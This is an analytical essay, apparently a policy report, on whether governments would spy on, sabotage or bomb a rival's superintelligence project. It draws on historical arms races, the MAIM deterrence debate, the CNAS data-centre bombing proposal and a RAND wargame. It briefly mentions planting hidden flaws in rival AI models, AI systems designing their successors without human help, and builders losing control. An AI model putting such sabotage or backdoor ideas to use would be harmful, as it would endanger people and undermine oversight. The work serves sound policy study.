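Allison's count of 12 wars in 16 cases has several problems as a forecast. Even if the cases were a random sample, the true rate of war could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 93%. They are not a random sample, and rivalries that ended quietly are easier to overlook. If Allison had missed five peaceful transitions, the rate would fall to 12 in 21, or 57%. None of the 12 wars began after 1945, and the Cold War is one of the four peaceful cases, so nuclear weapons may have changed the odds. The rivalries also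 lasted for decades, and states fought for many reasons besides fear of a new weapon.

*Unfair fights*, a study of preventive conflict and early nuclear capability, challenges the idea behind Allison's count. Extending existing models of bargaining and war, it finds that preventive conflict is more likely when the two sides start out more unequal, and that it is less dangerous than scholars have assumed for a rising state to catch up with and overtake its rival. This fits the nuclear cases better than Allison's count does, since Israel attacked much weaker states while the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other. The United States and China are closer to being equals, so a preventive war between them over AI should be less likely than 75%.

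### How a superintelligence project compares with a bomb programme

Rivals can find a data centre or a reactor more easily than they can tell what it is for. Fuhrmann notes that a civilian reactor can also produce plutonium for weapons, and that inspections at Osirak did not convince Israel that Iraq's intentions were peaceful. A data centre's purpose is even harder to determine, because the same chips can run an online shop or train a dangerous system. Inspectors who only counted buildings and chips would do little to reassure a hostile government.

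Iraq and Syria were vulnerable because each relied on one facility. A leading AI country has many data centres, so it is more like Iran. Bombing a reactor destroys equipment that takes years to replace, but an AI developer that had stored copies of its model's weights elsewhere could resume work on other machines. An attack would therefore probably cause the longest delay if it came before the decisive system was trained, but the attacker would then have the weakest evidence that the system would work.

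Deciding when to act could be harder with superintelligence than it was with China's bomb. The United States had years to debate China's nuclear program, and China's first test proved that the weapon worked. AI capabilities might advance within months, and a rival could build a superintelligence without any public event like a nuclear test to reveal it.

These cases are only partial precedents for a privately owned project, because the programmes belonged to states, although foreign companies and engineers worked on some of them. The Osirak raid killed a French civilian, and West Germany was helping to build the Iranian power plant that Iraq bombed in the 1980s. An AI company may have customers, investors and staff in many countries, including the attacker's own, so an attack could harm the attacker's economy and its allies. But a rival may have legal ways to pressure a company that it would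 lack against a weapons laboratory, such as closing its markets to the company's products.

The leading AI builders' home countries already have nuclear weapons, unlike almost every country that has suffered an open attack on its nuclear programme. Judging by past cases, their rivals would probably plan a strike but not carry it out, and would try espionage and perhaps covert sabotage instead. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to consider attacking the nuclear programmes of more autocratic countries. This suggests that the United States would be more inclined to consider attacking a Chinese project than China an American one, but it is a weak guide because their data contain no nuclear-armed targets.

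Two fears about superintelligence have no parallel in these cases. Some people expect a superintelligence to disarm an established nuclear arsenal, but none of the would-be attackers expected that of their rival's weapon. The builders of a superintelligence might also lose control of it, whereas a bomb was dangerous mainly because of what its owner might do with it.

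## How accurately did earlier racers judge their rivals?

A government that learns of a rival's project has to judge how far along the project is and what the rival wants. In each of the four races below, at least one side misjudged its rival and acted on the mistake.

| Race | What one side believed | What was true | What the belief led to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany, battleships, 1906–12 | Germany might have 17 or even 21 dreadnoughts by spring 1912 | It had 10 | Britain ordered eight in a year instead of two |
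| United States and Germany, atomic bomb, 1942–44 | Germany was ahead | Germany had given up on a large programme | The United States hurried to build a bomb first |
| United States and Soviet Union, missiles, 1957–61 | The Soviet Union would have 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 | It had four | The United States started or sped up about a dozen weapons programmes |
| Soviet Union and United States, biological weapons, after 1969 | The United States was still making them in secret | It had stopped | The Soviet Union made more anthrax |

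Dreadnoughts were battleships armed mainly with heavy guns, named after the British ship that made earlier battleships obsolete. These cases are famous partly because the mistakes were so large, so they can't show how often governments misjudge their rivals. They are better evidence of how such mistakes happen.

### Judging a rival by what it could build

Between 1905 and 1908, British naval attachés toured German shipyards and saw Krupp, Germany's main arms manufacturer, enlarging its gun works. The head of British naval intelligence concluded that Germany could now build battleships about as fast as Britain. In late 1908 the Admiralty learned that German shipyards had received early promises of contracts for ships in the next year's programme and were already collecting materials. The Admiralty assumed that ships begun early would be finished early.

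Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that the reports of early contracts were true. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed Germany's naval expansion, admitted to two of the contracts in March 1909, but said he had only wanted a better price. The ships were not finished early. German yards needed 36 to 40 months to build a large warship, while British intelligence feared they could build one in little more than two years. The attachés had seen the excellent shipyards, but not the late deliveries of armour and hasty design changes that slowed the work.

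The Admiralty also had a harmless explanation. Philip Dumas, the attaché in Berlin until July 1908, later claimed to have told his superiors that Germany was starting ships early to keep shipyard workers employed during a slump. But Tirpitz had denied ordering ships ahead of schedule, and once the Admiralty caught him doing it, it put little trust in his other assurances.

Half a century later, American analysts made a similar mistake about Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles, which could hit the United States from Soviet territory. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. The history in Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, compares an American forecast approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have:

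| Date | Actual launchers | Forecast by most agencies | Forecast by the US Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

American analysts could see that the first Soviet missile worked and that testing continued, so they expected the Soviet Union to deploy it widely. But the missile was bulky and could not stay fueled for long. Soviet leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better design. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the American mistake by announcing in February 1959 that mass production was under way, which CIA analysts accepted as fact.

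By early 1960, American intelligence had not identified any Soviet missile launch sites outside the test range. One CIA analyst estimated that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence. Each service also had a financial interest in the estimates. In August 1960 the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, predicted 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy predicted 200.

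Satellite photographs and intelligence from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, settled the argument in 1961. That September, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) put the current Soviet force at 10 to 25 missile launchers and predicted 75 to 125 by mid-1963. The prediction was right because analysts could now count launch complexes under construction and knew that each took about 18 months to two years to build. The Air Force still dissented, partly because it took the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as evidence of a larger missile force.

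Better intelligence might not have prevented all of the American reaction. In a 1968 talking paper, *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"*, the CIA said its estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It blamed the impression made by Soviet missile tests and space flights, and public comparisons of Soviet capabilities with American plans. The CIA had an interest in defending its estimates, but the shock of the first satellite came before the most inflated forecasts.

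### Secret programmes

The United States overestimated Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb, then underestimated the Soviet Union's. According to the Nuclear Museum, Germany had concluded by the end of 1942 that an atomic bomb was unlikely to succeed. It continued research but never built anything like the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. American scientists and officials still feared a German bomb, partly because the physicist Werner Heisenberg was working for the Nazis. The historian Houghton writes that American experts later thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union had one almost four years earlier.

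The United States and the Soviet Union misjudged each other over biological weapons. The United States announced the end of its offensive programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). In 1972 both countries signed a convention banning such weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Soviet Union was then beginning an expansion that made its own programme the largest in history.

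The Soviet biological weapons programme included five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories that operated under the cover of civilian bodies such as the health ministry. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that its full scale emerged only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. So the United States underestimated this programme for much longer than it had overestimated Soviet missiles. A government has less reason to keep looking for a programme it thinks is small or has ended than for a large missile force it wrongly fears.

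Soviet officials believed the United States was cheating. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes findings by Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas that American intelligence may have encouraged this belief by spreading false stories about a secret American programme. They think this at least led the Soviet Union to produce more of an anthrax weapon. It doesn't explain the whole Soviet effort, which had begun in the 1920s.

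### Will firmness deter a rival or provoke it?

Robert Jervis described two opposite ways that misjudgements lead to war in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, a government mistakes a rival that wants only safety for an aggressor and builds up its forces, and the frightened rival responds in kind. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand. If a government shows restraint, the rival concludes that the government is weak and demands or seizes more.

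According to a teaching memo from MIT OpenCourseWare, in both the spiral model and the deterrence model a state brings on war through a policy it wrongly expects to make its rival comply. That policy is a threat in the spiral model and a concession in the deterrence model. Whether a threat or a concession is the better choice therefore depends on the rival's aims.

Suppose holding back is worth 6 to a government if its rival wants only safety and 0 if the rival wants to expand. Being firm is worth 2 if the rival wants only safety, because firmness starts a race, and 3 if the rival wants to expand, because firmness deters it. Holding back is then better if the government is more than 3/7 (about 43%) sure that its rival wants only safety.

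Watching a rival arm may not reveal much about its motives, because rivals that want to expand and rivals that are frightened both build weapons, keep secrets and say they are defending themselves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival that wants to expand would arm 90% of the time and a frightened one 70% of the time. A government that first thought the two equally likely would, after seeing the rival arm, put the chance that the rival wanted only safety at 44%. The government would still be close to indifferent between two opposite policies, which illustrates why participants couldn't tell which model applied.

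None of the four races is a pure example of either model. The naval race is closest to the deterrence model in its origins. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker 2015) describes a German plan to build a fleet strong enough to coerce Britain into accepting Germany as an equal global empire. But by 1909 the race also resembled a spiral, as Germans feared an imminent British attack and the British suspected Germany of building ships secretly. British firmness didn't make Tirpitz stop, even after Britain had clearly won. Historians still disagree about how much the German threat shaped British naval policy, so it is not surprising that ministers disagreed in 1909.

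The missile gap is a better example of the spiral model, at least on the American side. The United States armed against a force that did not exist, which gave the Soviet Union more reason to build one. A later estimate published by the Office of the Historian put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964. But the Soviet Union was already designing its next missiles in 1958, so it would probably have built many of them anyway. Khrushchev had also boasted of missiles he didn't have while pressing the West over Berlin, and giving way would have rewarded the bluff.

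For Soviet officials who believed the false stories, the biological programme was partly a response to a threat, as in the spiral model. The programme appears to fit the deterrence model because the United States held back while the Soviet Union expanded, but these officials could not have been taking advantage of American restraint they didn't believe in. The convention did nothing to correct their beliefs, since it provided for no routine inspections.

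The American scientists who feared Nazi Germany were right that it wanted to expand but wrong about its bomb programme. Neither of Jervis's models covers this mistake, because both are mainly about how a rival will react to pressure or concessions, and Germany's decision not to build a large programme was not a reaction to the Manhattan Project.

### Racing on without a rival

The American Alsos Mission followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later wrote that papers captured at Strasbourg in November 1944 proved that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research. U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him as saying that this was eight months before the first American test. The Manhattan Project continued, and the United States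 dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the project out of fear of a German bomb, left when he learned that there would not be one, but hardly anyone followed him.

The bomb still had a purpose after the German threat ended, because Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use it against Japan. Some officials were also thinking of the Soviet Union as the next rival. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later testified that he had regarded it as the enemy almost from the start.

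By late 1944 the United States had also built the plants that produced the bomb's material, so finishing the bomb would cost much less than the country had already spent. The options model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* can show why this matters even to a perfectly rational government. In the earlier example, a developer without a rival waited until the system was worth 10, because it still had to spend 4 and faced an expected loss of 4 from catastrophe. If it had already spent three-quarters of that money, it would go ahead once the system was worth 6.25.

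This makes it risky to assume that a superintelligence project would stop if its rival dropped out. The builders might have spent most of the money by then, and they would still expect profits, medical advances or military advantages over someone else. The models of racing suggest that a leader without a close rival can take more care, but not that it will stop building. Anyone who wanted the project to stop at that point would have to arrange it before new reasons for finishing replaced the original one.

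### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have tested this by comparing military disputes that followed an arms race with those that did not. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 disputes. For each, he multiplied the two sides' rates of military growth, so the result was high only if both had been arming quickly. Disputes that followed an arms race nearly always became wars, and the others almost never did.

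Critics objected to both Wallace's index and his choice of disputes. The index could count a build-up by one side as a race, and others could not reproduce it because he had not published it. He had also split the world wars into many separate disputes between pairs of countries, and these supplied most of his evidence. Paul Diehl re-examined the question in 1983 with a different measure and found no clear link between arms races and escalation. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried the competing measures on several sets of disputes and found a link every time, though a weaker one than Wallace's. Her result hardly changed when she left out the world war disputes.

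| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 (one of several tests) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl and Sample disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They found similar rates of war in disputes that followed an arms race, but Diehl had only 13 such disputes. The gap he found between disputes with and without an arms race is large enough that chance would produce one that size about three times in ten, compared with about three times in 10,000 for Sample's. Sample also found that many disputes Wallace and Diehl had counted as ending peacefully were between countries that went to war within five years.

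In Sample's figures, a dispute was about three times as likely to become a war if both sides had been arming, but nearly three-quarters of the disputes in which both sides had been arming did not become wars. The data leave out arms races that never produced a military dispute, so they don't give the chance that an arms race ends in war. They also don't show that the races caused the wars. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if, for example, a quarrel over territory led hostile countries both to arm and to fight.

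The naval race suggests that an arms race can contribute to war indirectly. Bönker writes that the naval race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, but it made Britain and Germany more hostile and left less room for diplomacy. Losing the race also made Germany's leaders more afraid of losing their place as a world power, which encouraged them to take risks in the crisis that July. An AI race could have similar effects even if nobody fought over AI. The 26% figure is a poor guide to how likely those effects are, because the studies measured military build-ups and companies buy chips mainly to make money.

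### Predicting whether rivals react, and how strongly

A government that thinks a rival is seeking superiority usually responds. In all four races, the side that felt threatened either increased its own efforts or continued a programme it had already begun. The size of the response is much harder to predict. In 1909, British ministers who wanted to save money favoured four new dreadnoughts, while the Admiralty first asked for six and then for eight. Parliament approved eight, with the option to cancel four if Germany negotiated, according to Weapons and Warfare. A German official who correctly expected Britain to respond could still have misjudged the number of ships by a factor of two.

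Tirpitz wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. By 1914 Britain had built or was building 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers, so he needed 30 and had 26. He came close to his target in ships but badly misjudged the politics. He expected a large fleet to make Britain accommodate Germany, but Britain raised taxes to stay ahead and planned a blockade.

A rival can't react to a project it hasn't noticed, as the Soviet biological programme shows. If it has noticed the project, it reacts to its own estimate, which secrecy can make too high or too low. Outsiders can forecast roughly when a data centre will open, as they could with the launch complexes of 1961, but not what its developers will achieve. If a leading AI developer stopped publishing its results, one rival might think the project had stalled, and another might think it was almost finished.

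## Can the threat of sabotage hold back the leader?

A rival can threaten to sabotage the leader's project even if it can't tell how close the leader is to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would let a competitor turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance, so any state that tried could expect its rivals to disable its project first. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

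MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would sabotage its rival's project before the rival had attacked anyone. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare such sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

### A prediction and a recommendation

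MAIM is partly a prediction that rivals will sabotage any bid for dominance, and that the great powers are already close to deterring each other this way. It is also a recommendation that governments make this deterrence more stable by telling each other what would provoke sabotage, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the recommendation is dangerous.

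The proposed escalation runs from espionage to military strikes and could end with attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the leader several chances to back down.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue for the prediction partly on the grounds that sabotage is feasible. Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies also need little encouragement to spy on a rival's technology and prepare attacks on it, since that is their job even when the stakes are low.

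None of this shows that a government would go through with an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that states would have the foresight to consider such aggressive measures. Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that one country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that analysts in both countries understand the stakes, and that a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems did all the research.

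*Refining MAIM* (2025) is by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence. He asks why, apart from export controls, no threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress were yet visible. Covert sabotage might have escaped notice, but a threat can't deter a leader that hasn't noticed it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is plausible, but it makes MAIM a forecast of how governments will think, rather than a description of how they thought in 2025.

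The threat of sabotage can deter the leader only if a rival notices a dangerous project in time and the leader knows roughly what would provoke an attack. The attack must do lasting damage, and the leader must believe that the rival would risk retaliation to carry it out. The leader must also believe that stopping the project would keep the rival from attacking.

### Noticing in time

Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. Abecassis objects that this comes very late. If the process moved fast enough, a rival might not have time to recognise it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would be long enough to disrupt it.

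Spies may well learn that a recursion has begun. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, describes a 2025 study, circulated inside the Trump White House, which found that none of the new American AI data centres was safe from Chinese spying. But spies could not be sure from a stolen progress report how dangerous the system was. Abecassis notes that even developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and that a model can improve considerably after its main training ends.

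In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney adds that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than tracking its development. He also thinks influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If those doubts persisted and proved wrong, Chinese leaders could have excellent intelligence about an American project and still not see it as a threat.

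Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see, and it would get inspections only after the threat had worked. The state might instead have to threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, which would look like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with ordinary espionage and develop into agreed verification. This works only if espionage is good enough at the start.

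### A recognisable threshold

Even a rival with good intelligence might not know when to act. AI systems can take over research gradually, so a developer could approach full recursion in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. This work is also hard to distinguish from ordinary business. A company that trains a better programming model has probably also made a better AI researcher, whether or not it meant to.

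Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get a plane shot down, but it is probably more careful than if it knew nobody would fire.

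These examples support the general point, but they help MAIM less than they seem to. Both sides would immediately notice a blackout or an aircraft over the border, but they might disagree about whether a training run had crossed a vague line. We also can't tell how much the generals' warnings protected the power grid, since rivals may have had other reasons not to attack it.

Abecassis would move the threshold much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of computing power in data centres. Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, made a similar proposal in 2023, when he called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Chip factories and data centres are easier to monitor than research, and an early limit leaves more time to react. But it would delay many useful applications of AI, so the leader would give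 up more by complying. Hendrycks and Khoja don't rule out earlier limits, and think the inspections they propose could help enforce them.

### Delay or defeat

Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually delay a project without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier copy. Attacks on hardware would be difficult because the chips are spread over many sites and belong to different operators, who could switch them off before the damage spread. Even Stuxnet, he says, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

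An attacker might do more harm by undermining trust in a rival's AI than by damaging its machines. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden flaws into American models, or merely claim that it had. The United States might then be afraid to use them militarily, and would find it harder to turn a lead in AI into dominance.

How much a delay matters also depends on how far ahead the leader is. A six-month setback would put a leader with a three-month lead behind, but would leave one with a two-year lead well ahead. So in a close race, sabotage is useful even to a state that only wants to win. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China attacked American projects while speeding up its own, and thinks a negotiated slowdown would be more likely if China offered to hold back too.

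Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM could be worthwhile even if it didn't prevent superintelligence. If rivals threatened the riskiest methods most severely, developers would have a reason to choose safer ones. Protecting a project would also take money and effort away from research. This argument is more modest and easier to believe than the claim that rivals will stop any bid for dominance.

### Willingness to attack, and to refrain

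A rival that could stop the leader might be afraid to try. Delaney notes that AI is so closely tied to economic and military power that a limited attack could look like the start of a larger one. Chinese missiles are a particular danger because the United States apparently couldn't tell whether a long-range missile heading for a data centre carried a nuclear warhead.

Wildeford and Delaney argued earlier that MAIM lacked the reliable retaliation of nuclear deterrence, and that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that neither point matters, because the prospect of losing the project is a deterrent whoever causes the loss. They are right about the leader's expected loss, but the victim can't learn from an anonymous attack what it is supposed to stop doing, and might even mistake the attack for an accident. Hendrycks and Khoja also propose that the early steps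 serve as warnings, which requires the leader to know who is sending them and why.

Escalating gradually would let a rival show its resolve without starting with missile strikes. It would also give the leader time to repair its systems, strengthen its defences and retaliate at the same level. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, Delaney writes, so American officials might mistake a serious threat for a bluff.

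The last condition gets less attention than the others. A leader has little reason to stop if its rival will sabotage it anyway. If intelligence agencies routinely attack competitors' technology, the threat of sabotage is believable, but a leader that complied could still expect intrusions. A rival that had planted hidden access to the leader's systems would also struggle to prove it had removed that access. Verification might assure the rival that the leader has stopped, but the leader also needs assurance that the rival won't sabotage it.

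The leader can also try to reassure its rival by promising not to use superintelligence against it. The commitment problem applies to this promise, though Delaney sees one reason why a dominant United States might leave China alone. Even if the United States were certain to win a confrontation, overthrowing China's government might not be worth the losses if China still had some working nuclear weapons, or if the United States would lose valuable trade and growth.

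### How often the leader would still finish

Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of detecting the leader's project in time, and sabotage then has a 50% chance of stopping it. The rival stops the project 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time, so the leader finishes 70% of the time. The table shows the results for other invented figures.

| Situation | Chance of detection | Chance that sabotage then works | Leader finishes |
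|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Leader hides or hurries | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Leader hardens the project | 60% | 20% | 88% |
| Leader does both | 40% | 20% | 92% |
| Rival can try twice | 60% | 75% | 55% |
| Rival has better spies and better methods | 90% | 70% | 37% |

Repeated attacks can't make up for poor detection, because a rival that could keep attacking until it succeeded would still miss the 40% of projects it never noticed.

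Whether a 30% risk of sabotage deters the leader depends on what it would get by stopping. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on the proposal, argues that a state would be about as badly off if it halted its programme as if it were attacked, since it would lose the programme either way (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja). On that assumption, even a 99% chance of sabotage wouldn't deter the leader, because it would still have a 1% chance of success if it continued and no chance if it stopped.

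The assumption is too strong if a leader that complies can keep developing AI by slower and safer methods. Suppose finishing is worth 10 to the leader, losing the project to sabotage is worth 0, and continuing safely is worth 4. With a 70% chance of finishing, pressing on has an expected value of 7, so the leader presses on. It would comply only if its chance of finishing fell below 40%, as in the last row of the table. If it thought its rival would wreck even a compliant project one time in four, continuing safely would be worth only 3, and it would press on at any chance above 30%.

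The rival could make up for unreliable sabotage by threatening a heavier penalty. In the starting case, the leader would hold back only if a sabotaged project left it worse off than −10, meaning that failure would hurt it more than success would help it. Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an attempt likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which adds a penalty beyond the failure. He thinks sabotage can't deny success reliably enough, so MAIM would have to rely on punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Such punishment is more likely to lead to a wider war.

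However, leaders don't always maximise their average payoff. Abecassis accepts that a cautious government might give up a project with a high chance of failure even when continuing offered the better average payoff. He also thinks extreme stakes could make leaders accept risks they would normally refuse, so their caution may not be reliable.

### Racing, hiding and hardening

Each way of protecting a project from sabotage reduces safety. Hurrying gives rivals less time to detect the project but leaves the developer less time for precautions. A published threshold could make this worse, since a leader close to it would be safest from sabotage if it crossed quickly and finished before its rivals were ready. Hiding the project makes detection less likely, but rivals who find signs of it may assume the worst.

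Hardening AI projects against sabotage could change which attack a rival chooses. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. In the table, hardening raises the leader's chance of finishing from 70% to 88% against the same sabotage. A rival frightened enough to accept the danger might then consider force.

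For this reason, MAIM's proponents want states to avoid drastic hardening. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that fortified its project after repeated warnings and refused to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions. Frelinger and Mueller disagree because they expect their plan for a more resilient American AI industry to deter conflict. Both could be right about different rivals. A rival that expected to survive losing the race might give up on an attack that would probably fail, while one that feared destruction might choose a more violent attack.

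Following MAIM's advice could also make theft easier. A rival state that can sabotage a project may also be able to steal from it, and thieves or terrorists could use some of the same weaknesses. Building data centres away from cities and military bases, by contrast, would reduce deaths in an attack without making the systems easier to steal.

Delaney shows that the right policy depends on which outcome a government fears most. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause may accept some risk of conflict to force one, and would leave projects visible and vulnerable. Someone more worried about nuclear war or Chinese power would want the United States to protect its data centres and commit to severe retaliation. Delaney thinks both should support research into verification to keep an agreement possible. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*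 proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats.

### A one-in-four estimate

Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI development by at least six months. If they did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%.

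These are one researcher's judgements, but they show that someone can find the logic of MAIM fairly persuasive and still think it will probably fail. The standard for success is also low, since a six-month delay is much less than preventing the United States from building a superintelligence alone.

Delaney's figures also imply a 42% chance that China both fears American superintelligence and launches damaging attacks. In four out of ten such cases the United States doesn't back down, which makes a 17% chance of serious attacks on a nuclear-armed state that refuses to give way. The United States might rebuild and carry on, so this is not the probability of war. But it is large compared with the 25% chance of success, and anyone who recommends MAIM has to accept both. Delaney notes that the steps also affect one another, because China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United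 States to escalate.

### The threat to bomb Chinese data centres

*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 CNAS paper by former White House official Jacob Stokes, considers how the United States could stop China from building AGI first. One option is sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, which Stokes thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He calls the last option, destroying data centres with missiles and bombs, the most dangerous, with the greatest risk of escalation.

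Stokes also writes that bombing would cross an important threshold that the United States and China have never crossed (quoted in Dir.bg's Bulgarian news report *Съветник на Обама*). The study also recommends channels of communication with China. But according to Dir.bg, it does not discuss how China would probably respond to the bombing of its data centres. This is a serious gap, because whether bombing makes sense depends largely on that response.

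The coverage left out most of these cautions. TechRadar ran a headline in which a former official says the United States should bomb Chinese data centres. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It reported that Stokes had acknowledged the danger of escalation, but it stressed CNAS's close ties to government and suggested that the idea could become official policy. It also noted that both countries have nuclear weapons. In *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported criticism of the proposal as extremely reckless, because it used a technology that did not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure.

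In an earlier dispute about MAIM, Rehman and his co-authors called threats to sabotage superintelligence "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the bid for dominance is the aggression and sabotage is self-defence. The Global Times editorial does not accept this distinction. It describes the threat as part of a wider American attempt to contain China's technology, and does not suggest that China should slow down to avoid an attack. It calls for international cooperation on AI as an alternative to such threats, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threats to lead to cooperation.

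This is only modest evidence about how the Chinese government would react. A newspaper has reasons to sound defiant, and officials might privately take precautions that it would never recommend in print. The CNAS study is also a poor test of MAIM, because it is about stopping China from getting ahead rather than offering mutual restraint. A government threat that covered a specific activity and bound both sides might be received differently. Still, the reaction suggests that a state planning such a threat shouldn't count on its rival to see it as defensive or notice its conditions.

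### Iran's attacks on data centres

States have already attacked commercial data centres. *Data Center Warfare* (Vogt and Kollars, 2026) recounts how Iran retaliated with missiles and drones after the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026. Iran's targets in the Gulf included Amazon cloud data centres. TechRadar cites those strikes as a sign that bombing can be an effective way to disable AI systems.

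Iran's attacks on data centres show that these sites are vulnerable and that a country at war may treat them as targets. The attacks provide little evidence about whether a state would start a conflict to stop a rival's AI project. Iran was already under attack, so it did not have to decide whether to begin a war, and it was retaliating rather than trying to prevent a superintelligence. Temporarily disabling a cloud service is also much easier than permanently stopping an AI developer.

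Most American and Chinese data centres are also on their owners' home territory, which Vogt and Kollars think protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. But Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish during a war over Taiwan than they do in peacetime.

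## How well do wargames, experiments and forecasts predict the response?

No government has had to respond to a rival's superintelligence, so researchers have put officials through simulated crises to see what they would recommend, and paid volunteers to compete in simplified races.

### A Chinese programme to reach AGI in a year

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, in which players advise the American president. They first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company announces that its system has passed what it considers the threshold for AGI, and asks for direct government support.

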